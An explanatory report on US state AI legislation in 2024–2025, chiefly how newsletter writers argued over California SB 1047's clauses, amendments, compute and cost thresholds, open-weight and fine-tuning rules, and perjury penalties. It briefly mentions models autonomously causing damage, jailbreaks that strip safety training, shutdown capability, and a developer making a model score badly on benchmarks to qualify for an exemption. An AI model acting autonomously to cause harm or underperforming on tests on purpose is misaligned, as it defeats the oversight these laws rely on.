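# Policy newsletters and US state AI bills, 2024 to 2025: SB 1047, its successors and federal preemption

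## The bills, the writers and how a state bill becomes law

Congress passed no general law on artificial intelligence in 2024 or 2025, and state legislatures took up the issue instead. California debated rules for the companies that build the largest AI models. Colorado, and later Virginia and Texas, took up rules for businesses that use AI to help decide who gets a job, a loan or an apartment. Much of the public argument about these bills took place in policy newsletters, which are regular email or web publications, often by a single author, that analyze legislation for specialists. Newsletter writers quoted the bills clause by clause and disagreed, sometimes sharply, about what the clauses meant. More than once, a legislator later rewrote a disputed clause.

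Six bills matter most. The letters mark the chamber where a bill began, SB for a state senate and HB for a state house.

- California SB 1047 (2024): safety duties for developers of the most expensive AI models, aimed at mass-casualty or very costly disasters. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.
- Colorado SB 24-205 (2024): duties for companies that build or use AI systems for important decisions about people. Governor Jared Polis signed it, and in 2026 signed its replacement.
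- Virginia HB 2094 (2025): a bill close to Colorado's. Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed it.
- Texas HB 1709 (filed in December 2024): a broader bill of the same family. Its author replaced it with a narrower one.
- California SB 53 (2025): the successor to SB 1047, built around disclosure. Newsom signed it.
- New York's RAISE Act (2025): safety and reporting duties for the largest developers. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027.

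### The writers

Dean Ball, who writes the newsletter Hyperdimensional, attacked SB 1047 in the week it appeared. In that first essay, *California's Effort to Strangle AI*, he mentioned his job at the Hoover Institution, a research center at Stanford, said he was writing for himself, and warned readers that he was not a lawyer. Later that year he moved to the Mercatus Center, a free-market research center at George Mason University, and Lawfare, a legal-affairs site, introduced him as a research fellow there when it discussed Newsom's veto. Later accounts tend to describe him as a Mercatus scholar, which is right for most of 2024 but not for the first essay. In 2025 he worked in the White House for some months.

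Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason, heads Mercatus and co-writes the blog Marginal Revolution. In Hyperdimensional's *A Rebuttal to Zvi Mowshowitz*, Ball credited a link on that blog with most of the attention his first essay received. Zvi Mowshowitz publishes Don't Worry About the Vase independently, and Ball estimated that he wrote well over 10,000 words a week. Mowshowitz became the bill's most persistent newsletter defender, but his first post on it, *On the Proposed California SB 1047*, included a general objection to California acting as if it were the federal government.

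Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes Astral Codex Ten, was also skeptical at first. In *Asterisk/Zvi on California's AI Bill*, he told readers that Mowshowitz had looked more closely and found "actually a pretty good bill."

On the other side, Brian Chau wrote From the New World while running Alliance for the Future, an advocacy group opposed to most AI regulation. Adam Thierer worked at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, and published much of his commentary there. The journalist Timothy B. Lee writes Understanding AI. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor wrote AI Snake Oil. Rohit Krishnan, an essayist with a background in investing, writes Strange Loop Canon.

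Mowshowitz, in *Why Is Everyone Suddenly Furious About AI Regulation?*, described months of relative quiet about SB 1047 and then a burst of strong objections on Twitter and Substack within about a week. In this report, "campaign" means only that many writers pushed in the same direction, and it implies coordination only where a document shows it. Cowen headed the center that hired Ball. From the New World ended its case against SB 1047 with a reading list that linked to R Street and several other critics. Such links are evidence that the critics read one another's work, but not that they planned together.

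### How the text changes on its way to the governor

The six bills went through five legislatures with similar procedures, so this paragraph describes only California's. A legislator introduces a bill, and that chamber's rules committee assigns it to policy committees by subject. A bill that costs the state money also goes to the appropriations committee. According to the California Energy Commission's *Overview of Legislative Process*, a committee can reject a bill, pass it, pass it with amendments, or put it on the "suspense file," a holding list for a later hearing. The full chamber then votes, and an ordinary bill needs 21 of 40 senators or 41 of 80 Assembly members. The bill then goes through the same steps in the second chamber. If the second chamber changes the text, the first must vote to accept the changes, a step called concurrence.

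Before each hearing, committee staff write an analysis of the bill. Writers in the newsletter debates often cite these analyses because they explain in plain language what the staff think a clause does. They also name the outside groups that sponsor a bill. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) lists the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice as sponsors. It also says the bill had attracted a good deal of "misconception" and rebuts it in two paragraphs.

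A governor who receives a bill can sign it, veto it, or let it become law unsigned. California Globe gives the usual deadline as 12 days, or 30 for the hundreds of bills that arrive at the end of a session. Two thirds of each chamber can override a veto, and they have 60 days to do it, according to a chart from the California State Assembly.

FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* logs SB 1047's whole route in 2024:

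| Where the bill was | Dates of new texts | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| Senate | Feb 7 (introduced), Mar 20, Apr 8, Apr 16, Apr 30, May 16 | Committees 9–0, 11–0, 5–0; full Senate 32–1 on May 21 |
| Assembly | Jun 5, Jun 20, Jul 3, Aug 19, Aug 22 | Committees 8–0, 9–1, 11–3; full Assembly 48–16 on Aug 28 |
| Senate again | Final text on Sep 3 | Concurrence 30–9 on Aug 29 |
| Governor | None | Veto on Sep 29 |

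An override would have needed 54 votes in the Assembly, six more than the bill had won there. The middle column matters more to newsletter readers, because Senator Scott Wiener's bill went through ten amended versions in about five months, and an accurate criticism could go out of date overnight.

Ball, for example, objected in his first essay that the bill "applies to startups as well as large corporations." The introduced text covered models trained with more than a set amount of computing power and any model that could reasonably be expected to perform about as well, so a small company with an efficient method could fall under the law. In June Wiener deleted the performance test and added a condition that the computing power cost more than $100 million. By July, Ball's objection no longer applied to a startup that had spent a few million dollars on training. MultiState's *California Narrows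 Its Model-Level AI Proposal* presents the June amendment as an answer to critics' concerns.

The bill's defenders had the same problem. Encode Justice told a Senate committee in the spring of 2024 that the bill defined frontier models as those trained with more than 10^26 operations, which left out the performance test still in the text. The letter appears in a committee analysis on CalMatters' *SB 1047* page. In a footnote to that analysis, staff admitted that the words "in 2024" had stayed in the key definition by mistake and that Wiener had agreed to remove them. Even someone who read the bill literally could therefore criticize a provision that nobody intended.

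The fair way to check a claim about a bill is to compare it with the version current on the day the writer made it, and this report does so for critics and defenders alike. Late amendments can complicate the comparison. On August 15, 2024, the Assembly's appropriations committee passed SB 1047 with amendments that removed a proposed state agency and the penalty for perjury, as the European Audiovisual Observatory notes. The new text came out four days later. A claim made in such a gap has to be compared with both the printed bill and the announced changes. SB 53 was also rewritten late. An Assembly committee heard it in July 2025 and had to hear it again on September 11, after substantial amendments on the Assembly floor, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025). New York allows changes even later, because the governor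 and legislature can agree on a "chapter amendment" as a condition of signing and pass it afterwards.

Predictions, such as the claim that a law would drive companies out of California, have to be checked against later events rather than the bill's text. By December 2026, enough has happened to check some of them.

### Training compute and thresholds

A law about the most capable models has to define which models those are, usually by training compute. This is the total number of arithmetic steps that computers perform while training a model, measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. A common rule of thumb puts the total at 6 × parameters × tokens, where parameters are the numbers that training adjusts and tokens are the word fragments in the training data. A model with one trillion parameters trained on 17 trillion tokens would therefore take 6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13, or about 10^26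 FLOP.

SB 1047 set its threshold at a total of 10^26 operations, the same figure above which President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers to report to the federal government. Covington's *California Legislature Passes Landmark AI Safety Legislation* (2024) mistakenly gives the threshold in operations per second, which is a speed. The bill did use a speed to define a "computing cluster". The final text, in LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB1047 Compare Versions*, defined one as machines capable of at least 10^20 operations per second. A cluster running at exactly that speed would take about eleven and a half days to perform 10^26 operations.

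Compute stands in for capability, and a developer can plan and count it. In his first essay, which argued against the bill, Ball wrote that developers can forecast a model's rough benchmark scores before training but not every specific thing it will be able to do. This helps explain the appeal of using compute.

The weakness of a fixed compute threshold is that it covers less expensive training runs as the price of computing falls. Foley & Lardner (2024), a law firm, estimated in July 2024 that 10^26 FLOP cost about $100 million. If the price halved, the same training run would cost $50 million, and a threshold based on compute alone would start to apply to smaller companies. Chau raised this objection after the Senate vote, calling the threshold a moving target. A law that also required $100 million of spending would, at the lower price, cover only models trained with more than 2 × 10^26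 FLOP.

Better methods create the opposite problem, because a developer that gets the same capability from less compute can fall below the threshold. SB 1047's early performance test would have closed this gap, but the test was vague. SB 53 added a measure of company size. In July 2025 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed covering only developers that met a compute threshold and had annual revenue above $100 million, to exempt smaller startups.

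### Regulating models or regulating uses

SB 1047, SB 53 and the RAISE Act are model-based regulation. Their duties apply to developing and releasing a model, however it is later used. Opponents of SB 1047 described it similarly. *What You Need to Know About SB 1047* (Midha, 2024), published by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, called it a bill to regulate AI "at the model level." The Colorado law and similar measures are mainly use-based. They apply when a business uses AI for a "consequential decision," meaning one about a person's access to things like work, housing, credit or education.

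Before a company could spend $150 million and more than 10^26 FLOP training a general-purpose chatbot, the final SB 1047 would have required it to have a written safety and security protocol and the ability to shut the model down. These requirements would have applied even if the chatbot never found a customer. The bill would not have covered a large landlord whose software scores rental applications with a small statistical model. Colorado's 2024 law included a duty of reasonable care for both the software's developer and the landlord, as the "deployer," or business that uses the system. That duty never took effect. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* explains that the 2026 replacement dropped it and kept mostly disclosure and recordkeeping requirements.

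Opponents of model-based rules argued that a general-purpose tool has no fixed level of danger. Ball asked whether Apple could guarantee that a MacBook it had not yet built would never cause serious harm, given that every cybercrime involves a computer. According to Kohler (2024), in *All Eyes on Sacramento*, Google, Meta and OpenAI also argued that regulating how companies develop models, instead of the harms people cause with them, would slow innovation. Supporters replied that some harms are too large to deal with afterwards.

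That reply is strongest for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can withdraw it or cut off a user, but it can do neither once it has published the parameters, and other people can then remove the safety features. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who supported SB 1047, argued that open models therefore carry a risk of irreversible harm, and that forbidding illegal activity in the terms of service does not address it. Critics argued that if a developer is held responsible for what strangers do with modified copies, which SB 1047 called derivatives, the safest course is to stop publishing models.

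Use-based rules avoid that problem, but they apply to many more people. In 2024 only a handful of companies could afford a $100 million training run, while any sizable employer, lender or landlord might buy software that ranks applicants.

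## The first critiques of SB 1047, February to May 2024

Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 on February 7, 2024. Within about a week, Ball and Mowshowitz had each gone through it section by section, and they disagreed about nearly everything it would do. Their exchange already contained most of the arguments, and some of the mistakes, that filled Twitter and Substack that spring.

### The bill as introduced

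The California Senate's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) applied to "covered models." These were models trained with more than 10^26 operations, models that could "reasonably be expected to have similar performance" on common benchmarks (the standard tests developers use to compare models), and models that fell short on one benchmark but had "otherwise similar general capability."

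The duties depended on whether the model might have a "hazardous capability," meaning that someone could use it to cause certain disasters that would be much harder to cause without a covered model. These disasters were mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure; $500 million of damage from a model acting autonomously in ways that would be crimes for a human; and other threats of comparable severity.

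Before training began, the developer had to decide whether it could make a "positive safety determination." It could if it was able to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model would have a hazardous capability or come close to one, allowing for a safety margin and for changes others might later make to the model. For a model behind the frontier, the developer could also make the determination if it expected the model to score lower on every relevant benchmark than another model that already had one, or than a plainly harmless model that the bill did not cover.

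What happened next depended on the answer:

- A developer that could make the determination sent a certificate explaining why, under penalty of perjury, to the Frontier Model Division, a new office in the state's Department of Technology. Most of the bill's other duties then fell away.
- A developer that could not make it could usually still train the model, but had to take precautions first. These included protecting the model against theft, being able to shut it down, and writing a safety and security protocol. After training, the developer tested the model and could try again to make the determination. If it still could not, it could release the model with reasonable safeguards, unless an unreasonable risk of disaster remained.

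The attorney general could sue violators for up to 10% of the cost of developing the model, excluding labor, and up to 30% for later violations. A training run at the threshold cost roughly $100 million, so a first fine could reach about $10 million.

On April 16 Wiener renamed the determination a "limited duty exemption." In that day's text, a developer "may" decide before training whether a model qualifies, rather than "shall" as in the February bill. Writers in February therefore used a different name from writers in May for nearly the same provision.

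### Ball, Mowshowitz and the spring objections

Ball's Hyperdimensional essay came out the week Wiener introduced the bill. Besides the point about startups, he argued that the bill applied the precautionary principle (prove a technology is safe before using it) to training itself. He also wrote that it would "effectively outlaw all new open source AI models," possibly throughout the United States, and that a developer who was wrong about a model's safety would be guilty of a felony.

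Ball's main example was a phishing email. A hacker with poor English could tell a model that he ran IT at a wastewater plant and needed all employees to reset their passwords. Ball tried this with GPT-4, which wrote the email. He questioned how a developer could rule out a disaster that depends on how well the plant defends itself. The question is fair, but the example leaves out the bill's condition that the harm be significantly harder to cause without a covered model. If GPT-4 fell below the threshold for covered models, as most readers later assumed, a covered model added little, because GPT-4 could already write the email.

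Cowen linked to the essay on Marginal Revolution, and Mowshowitz found it there while preparing his own summary of the bill. He published the summary and a reply to Ball together, on February 14 according to a podcast listing of the post. In the summary, he mostly criticized the bill for being too weak. He wrote, for instance, that a developer could qualify for the benchmark shortcut by making its model do badly on the tests, and he doubted that the fines were large enough to matter. In his reply to the essay, he wrote that either he or Ball must be "extremely mistaken" about the bill.

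Ball replied in Hyperdimensional the same week. He conceded one point about open source but stood by his other arguments. He also objected to the suggestion that he opposed all AI regulation, since he had written in favor of reporting requirements for frontier models. He wrote that the two men disagreed about whether AI threatened human survival and that he did not expect either to persuade the other.

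The argument picked up again in April, when Ball wrote in *Dean Ball on the new California AI bill*, an email that Cowen published on Marginal Revolution, that the bill required developers to "guarantee" that their models had no hazardous capability. He also referred to models causing "tens of millions in damage," when the figure in the bill was $500 million. The burst of objections on social media came late in the month. Mowshowitz (2024), in *Q and A on Proposed SB 1047*, attributed it to a claim, which he thought was wrong, that the legislature had fast-tracked the bill. He responded individually to Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, Martin Casado of Andreessen Horowitz, Chau and several others. The magazine Asterisk ran a condensed version in May, and Alexander recommended both versions. By then, Wiener had amended the bill four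 times.

### Startups and the "similar performance" clause

Ball was right about the February text, whose performance clause did not exempt small companies. Wiener's announcement, which Mowshowitz quoted, said that the standards applied "only to the largest models, not startups," but the bill contained no such limit.

Mowshowitz instead wrote mostly about how many existing models the clause would catch. He counted three at most: GPT-4, Gemini Ultra and perhaps Claude. No open-weight model came close. Other early readers also thought the bill was about the biggest models. *California Senator Scott Wiener Introduced New Bill* (Marks, 2024), a law firm's client alert, described it as focused on large, state-of-the-art systems. Eric He (2024) reported in the Politico article *As Congress stalls on AI regulation, sweeping California proposal would set benchmark* that no covered models yet existed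 but that companies could develop them within a year.

Mowshowitz conceded that Meta and the French company Mistral might one day have to worry, but "not small start-ups." Ball pointed out that Mistral was less than a year old and almost certainly had fewer than 50 employees.

The first version of the clause did not specify whether the threshold would rise as models improved or stay at its 2024 level. By March 20 Wiener had reworded it to cover models expected to match or beat what more than 10^26 operations could produce "in 2024." This was clearer, but it strengthened Ball's argument about the future, because training methods improve and every year more companies can build a model as good as the best of 2024.

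In his *Q and A on Proposed SB 1047*, Mowshowitz accepted that the clause might reach many more companies by 2027. He thought this was acceptable because using less computing power does not make a model with the same abilities any safer. Companies behind the frontier could also use the exemption, provided that a company ahead of them had obtained one. He admitted that at the level of a future GPT-5, perhaps nobody could obtain an exemption in good faith. In that case, a small company with an efficient model would have faced the full set of duties.

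Chilson thought the clause was meant to stop smaller models from having lower compliance costs than their larger competitors. Mowshowitz replied that it was there because capable models were the dangerous ones. In their analysis for an April 2 hearing, Senate Judiciary Committee staff wrote that the definition "suffers from a lack of clarity" and asked who would decide which benchmarks counted. Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten, thought some vagueness was unavoidable because developers can game any benchmark that a law names.

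Months later, Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), which defended the bill, made the opposite mistake about its history. It gave computing power as the only test in the original definition, which had included the performance clause from the start.

### Duties before training

Ball had written that developers would have to take precautions before training a model. Mowshowitz replied, "I do not see any such rule here." The rule was in Section 22603(b), which begins "Before initiating training" and lists nine duties. Ball quoted it in his rebuttal and correctly called Mowshowitz "unambiguously wrong."

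Mowshowitz had also written that, unless he was missing something, nobody was saying a developer could not train. He had overlooked the ninth duty, which required a developer to refrain from training while there was an unreasonable risk that someone would use the model to cause a critical harm. Alexander wrote in May that this clause made less sense than the others, since a developer can only test a model that exists.

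Mowshowitz had summarized most of these duties correctly earlier in the same post. He seems to have objected to the phrase "precautionary principle." He regarded the certificate as an escape clause that let developers skip the precautions if they could show in advance that a model was safe, while everyone else took the precautions and trained anyway. This fairly describes how the two routes worked, apart from the ninth duty. By the spring, his Q&A listed the precautions as things a developer must do "in order to train the model."

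Some of the bill's opponents missed the second route. A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce told the Senate Judiciary Committee that the bill created a catch-22, because a developer could not train a model without a safety determination and could not make the determination without training. Committee staff answered that a developer only had to determine *whether* it could make one. They expected that most developers could not, and would put the protections in place and go ahead with training. Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, likewise objected in *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* that companies would have to certify a model's safety before they had begun testing it. The text gave even less support for that reading after April 16, when "shall" became "may."

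The amount of work the precautions would have required is less certain. Ball guessed that they would take months, perhaps years. The bill set no waiting period and required no official approval, so a developer could send the state its protocol and start. But one of the nine duties was to implement "all covered guidance," which in February included any best practice "generally recognized by relevant experts in academia or the nonprofit sector." No company could have known when its list was complete. Ball complained about this in his first essay, and the industry coalition complained to the committee. The April 16 text removed academic and nonprofit experts and the separate standards-setting bodies as sources of guidance, but kept official guidance and the industry's own practices.

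### Open-weight models

Ball's original claim, that the bill would effectively outlaw all new open-source models, was wrong. The bill placed no duties on developers of new open-weight models below the threshold. It also placed none on people who modified an existing model, because the duties stayed with the original developer. Ball accepted this point about modified models from Mowshowitz, with some doubts about the wording, and wrote that he should have said "new open-source foundation models," meaning the large models on which other people build.

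The narrower claim is much better. To make a positive safety determination for a covered model, a company would have had to allow for "posttraining modification," which the bill defined to include "removing safeguards." It would therefore have had to show that the model would lack the capability even after someone had stripped out its safety training. A company that could not show this would have needed reasonable safeguards to stop people from using the model, or any model derived from it, to cause a disaster. Few such safeguards exist for published weights, which are already on other people's computers.

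The bill would probably have stopped the release of an open-weight model that could help someone build a biological weapon. It could also have stopped the release of a harmless model whose developer could not show that it was harmless, and the two sides disagreed about this second case. Mowshowitz wrote that he could personally give reasonable assurance that every model publicly available in early 2024 lacked hazardous capabilities. Jessica Taylor, one of the critics he answered, did not see how any developer could honestly say that its protocol worked while "jailbreaks," tricks that get around a model's safety training, remained an unsolved problem.

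The writers disagreed less about the first group than their tone suggested. Mowshowitz thought that open weights were inherently unsafe once models became dangerous enough. Alexander agreed that the bill would eventually make publishing the most capable models impossible, and commented, "Sounds . . . good?" Ball thought open models made the world safer and more inventive, and worried about the same result.

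In the spring, critics also found a drafting flaw that made the bill worse for open models. A model could be modified without limit and still count as a "derivative" of the original. Quintin Pope and others pointed out that someone could take a harmless open model, spend a large sum on further training, and leave the original developer responsible for the result. Mowshowitz doubted that a court would allow this, but in Asterisk he called the definition the most serious problem in the bill. He proposed that responsibility should pass to the new developer once it had used 25% of the original training compute or 10^26 operations, whichever was lower. For a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25. Wiener addressed the problem in that summer's amendments.

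The clause on shutting models down also alarmed people who published open weights, although it was limited to copies in the developer's own possession.

### Prison for honest mistakes

Ball's most alarming claim was that a developer who turned out to be wrong about a model would be a felon. In his rebuttal, he said the developer would risk four years in jail and criticized Mowshowitz for not mentioning that risk.

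The penalty was real, but it was for perjury. In California, Brookings explains, a person commits perjury by willfully stating that something is true while knowing that it is false. A developer who tested a model carefully, believed the results and signed the certificate would not have committed a crime if the model later proved dangerous. Ball himself asked how an uncertain claim about the future could be "knowingly false testimony," and supposed that the provision might not stand, but he went on to "read and interpret the bill as written." The bill's text used the word perjury, which already had that legal meaning.

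The claim still spread, but without Ball's caveat. Chau wrote that the bill would make "a paperwork mistake" a felony. His group, Alliance for the Future, said in an appeal that the Frontier Model Division could "throw model developers in jail for the thoughtcrime of doing AI research." The division could issue guidance, collect fees and advise the attorney general, but it could not arrest or sue anyone. Chamber of Progress warned that a developer who failed to imagine every possible misuse might face a perjury charge, and in the same passage cited an op-ed by Ball in The Orange County Register.

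Alexander gave the simplest answer, that as a doctor he signed forms under penalty of perjury all the time and a wrong diagnosis did not send him to jail. Mowshowitz's *Q and A on Proposed SB 1047* cited 300 to 400 federal perjury prosecutions a year, out of more than 80,000 criminal cases, and nine convictions in California in 2022 for perjury, contempt and intimidation combined. These numbers are weaker evidence than they look, because state prosecutors would have handled a false certificate to a California agency. The California figure appears to be federal too, since he noted that none of the nine convictions came from the Northern District, which is a federal court district. Asterisk described the nine convictions as "only a handful of prosecutions," though not every prosecution ends in a conviction.

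He also overstated the protection for honest errors when he called good faith a complete defense. The February bill had no such provision. One was in place by March 20, but it was narrow. Under the California Senate's April 8 text, a developer that made a good-faith error in its determination counted as compliant only if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it had met the other duties. A developer that discovered its mistake six months after release could not use this provision. That developer would still not have committed perjury, but it might have faced a civil suit.

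Critics could reasonably fear a prosecutor with a grudge. Large developers run many tests, and some results will look worse than others. After a disaster, an ambitious prosecutor might argue that an executive had seen a bad result and signed anyway. Brookings mentions that some people raised this concern. The April 16 amendments strengthened it slightly by extending the penalty of perjury to the annual certificate of compliance, which developers without an exemption had to file.

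Legislators removed the perjury provisions in stages over the summer. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed amendments that eliminated the limited duty exemption, along with the certificate that Ball had originally objected to. In August the appropriations committee removed the penalty of perjury from the remaining documents. According to Brookings, California's ordinary civil liability for lying to the government replaced it. Wiener had insisted until then, correctly, that "Good faith mistakes are not perjury," but he gave up the clause. Brookings doubted that the change would matter much in practice because people are rarely convicted of perjury.

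### Reading a bill to the letter

These disputes reflected a disagreement about how to read a bill. Mowshowitz accused Ball of imagining a law that officials would enforce word for word, without common sense. Borrowing a joke from the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, he wrote that if all laws worked like that, everyone would be in jail within the week. Ball replied that he knew of no other practical way to analyze legislation.

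Ball's argument is strongest when both the law and its subject are new. Courts had decided almost nothing about AI, so there were no precedents to narrow a broad phrase. He argued that federal agencies had spent two decades interpreting old statutes as broadly as they could, and that officials sometimes enforce rules to the letter, as anyone who had tried to build a nuclear plant knew. A court might eventually adopt the sensible reading, but a young company could go bankrupt waiting for it. If enforcement depends on discretion, it also matters who exercises it, particularly once a technology becomes a political issue.

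He could have drawn more support from the February text. Section 7 instructed courts to construe the act liberally "to effectuate its purposes," which favored a broad reading of its duties. The text also said the attorney general "shall" sue on reasonable cause to believe that someone was violating the law, which on paper left no discretion. By April, committee staff were describing the bill as authorizing lawsuits but not requiring them.

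Mowshowitz argued persuasively that without discretion, a company could follow a rigid rule to the letter while defeating its purpose, so legislators who expected literal enforcement would have to write much stricter rules to get the same amount of safety. He also complained that critics made the same predictions about every AI bill regardless of its contents, which made it hard to learn from them which bills were worse. He thought it was an "excellent exercise" to imagine the state enforcing a bill in the worst possible faith, because that exposes loopholes and mistakes, but he didn't consider it a forecast of how the state would act.

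Neither Ball nor Mowshowitz stuck to his method. Ball left the bill's very broad definition of artificial intelligence out of his essay because he expected a court to narrow it. Mowshowitz, who repeatedly told his readers to read the bill, relied on its exact words whenever they favored developers, as with the exemption for derivative models.

While a bill is still in committee, the literal reading seems more useful, because a senator can quickly fix a bad definition that a defendant might need years of litigation to resolve. Mowshowitz himself proposed new wording for problems he expected judges to handle sensibly. The literal reading was worse at predicting what would happen to real developers, most clearly on perjury, where Ball read the bill without the criminal law it relied on.

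Alexander took a position between them. He thought that many critics did not understand how law works, and that this bill was better written than most. But he had just been discussing a book by Richard Hanania, which argues that courts gradually made the Civil Rights Act much stronger than its drafters intended, and he conceded that SB 1047 could turn out "excellent or terrible" depending on who interpreted it. He offered to bet that if it passed, no big AI company would leave California, Meta would not stop releasing open models in the near term, and companies would not report spending a large share of their budgets on compliance. The veto in September meant that no such bet could be settled.

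## Amendments on who and what SB 1047 covered, June to August 2024

Wiener changed the bill's scope several times while it was in the Assembly. He made the first changes himself on June 5, and FastDemocracy's log links the later texts of June 20, July 3 and August 19 to committee votes. All summer, critics argued that SB 1047 covered startups, academics and people who published open-weight models. Whether they were right sometimes depended on which version of the bill was current.

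### The $100 million test

The June 5 text dropped the "similar performance" clause and kept the threshold of 10^26 operations. It also required that the computing power cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices, a figure that would rise with inflation from 2026. This addressed the complaint about small companies with efficient methods.

Mowshowitz was dismayed, and in *SB 1047 Is Weakened* he called the bill "severely weakened". He wrote that the 10^26 compute threshold effectively no longer mattered, because the $100 million training-cost threshold would now determine which models the bill covered.

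His argument depends on the price of computing. He cited a rough estimate by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, that 10^26 operations cost about $70 million, or $110 million on rented A100s, an older type of chip. At the lower price, $100 million buys about 1.4 × 10^26 operations, so the May version of the bill would have covered a model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 and the June version would not. If the price halved to $35 million, the threshold would rise to about 2.9 × 10^26. At $110 million, the new condition would make no difference, because any run above 10^26 would already cost more than $100 million.

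Better training methods would add to the effect, because developers could train a more capable model with the same amount of computing. Under the old performance test, such progress would have brought more companies under the bill every year, which Ball had attacked and Mowshowitz had defended. The new test would instead leave stronger models uncovered, and Mowshowitz wrote that the law, which had "previously strengthened over time," now "weakens further."

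He didn't expect the loss to matter much in practice, because the leading companies would soon be spending far more than $100 million on a model. A company spending less would be behind them and could have claimed the limited duty exemption under the old text anyway.

That reassurance held for about two weeks, until the Assembly privacy committee removed the exemption. From June 20, the full set of duties applied to every model above the threshold, and the dollar test replaced the exemption as the way to separate models that had those duties from models that didn't.

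The committee also let the proposed Frontier Model Division reset the compute threshold starting in 2027, but not the $100 million cost threshold. Lowering the compute threshold would therefore have had almost no effect. If 10^26 operations cost $70 million, a run of 10^25 would cost $7 million and stay outside the law whatever the division decided. Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that if training runs of 10^26 operations became cheap and models of that size proved dangerous, the legislature might have to change the dollar figure.

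Good evidence shows where the $100 million threshold came from. Wiener (2024), in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, told the startup accelerator Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz that he wanted it to keep startups out of the bill. Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill* (2024) described a town hall on May 30 and a separate roundtable with founders, and reported that Wiener was responding to the pressure. Mowshowitz blamed lobbyists and exaggerated claims. Ball had raised the startup problem in February, but neither Wiener's letter nor the Bloomberg Law report credits him or any other newsletter writer.

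### When a modified model became someone else's responsibility

The June 5 text also addressed the flaw in the definition of a "derivative." If someone fine-tuned a model (trained it further on new data) with more than 25% of the computing power used to train the original, the result no longer counted as a derivative, and the original developer was no longer responsible for it.

Mowshowitz headed this part of his post "The Big Fix." His spring proposal had used the same percentage, with a cap of 10^26 operations, and he wrote that the new rule was essentially his. The matching percentage is the best evidence that a newsletter writer influenced the bill's scope that summer, but it isn't proof. A quarter is a round number, other critics had found the same flaw, and Bloomberg Law reported that Wiener had promised to protect open-source developers whose models others fine-tuned substantially.

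Two weeks later the committee replaced the percentage with a fixed threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations. Anyone who used at least that many operations to fine-tune a covered model would have become the developer of a new covered model. The table shows the amount of fine-tuning that would have shifted responsibility under each rule.

| Computing used for the original model | Mowshowitz's proposal | June 5 text | June 20 text |
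|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 2.5 × 10^25 | 2.5 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^25 |
| 2 × 10^26 | 5 × 10^25 | 5 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^25 |
| 10^27 | 10^26 | 2.5 × 10^26 | 3 × 10^25 |

The change hardly mattered for the smallest covered models, but for a model trained with 10^27 operations, the original developer's responsibility now ended once fine-tuning used 3% as much compute as the original training, instead of 25%. The fixed number was also easier to use. Under the percentage rule, a developer that let others fine-tune its model had to give them enough information to work out whether they had reached the threshold, which Mowshowitz said meant giving them the original compute figure to divide by four.

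Committee staff worried that the original developer was still responsible for too much. They cited leaked figures suggesting that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, while OpenAI told customers that 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens, were enough to begin changing a model's behavior. That is about one 65-millionth of the training data. Staff doubted that any company could guarantee a model's safety against further training of up to nearly a third of the original amount. This is a strong argument for a far lower threshold, but staff kept it high, gave no reason for choosing 3 × 10^25 operations, and left the Frontier Model Division to adjust it from 2027.

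The committee's amendments closed a loophole in the June 5 text, which exempted derivatives from most duties without requiring that they belong to someone else. A company could have trained a model, copied it to other machines and claimed that the copy was exempt. The committee made developers responsible for covered models and "covered model derivatives," and it defined derivatives to include unmodified copies. That definition became important in the debate about shutting models down.

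The last change to the fine-tuning rule, in August, required a person to spend more than $10 million on fine-tuning, as well as reach 3 × 10^25 operations, to count as a developer. At Clark's price, 3 × 10^25 operations cost $21 million, so the new condition changed nothing at first. It would have mattered once the price of 10^26 operations fell below about $33 million. Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, stressed in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that no agency could change the $10 million threshold.

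Several groups could claim some credit for the fine-tuning threshold. Andreessen Horowitz had complained in *Senate Bill 1047* (2024), a letter to Wiener dated August 2, that the bill covered fine-tuning regardless of cost. Calvin credited conversations with industry, academics and the open-source community. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), Wiener said the threshold reflected the open-source community's concerns. Silicon Republic's *California amends AI safety bill after Anthropic suggestions* (2024) attributed the August package to proposals from Anthropic and others. None of these three accounts mentions the Andreessen Horowitz letter, which was dated less than two weeks before the package.

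The fine-tuning rule still had loopholes. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) notes that fine-tuning apparently counted only if the starting model had been trained with more than 10^26 operations. Someone could have taken a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations, fine-tuned it with another 9 × 10^25, and perhaps stayed outside the law despite a total of 1.8 × 10^26.

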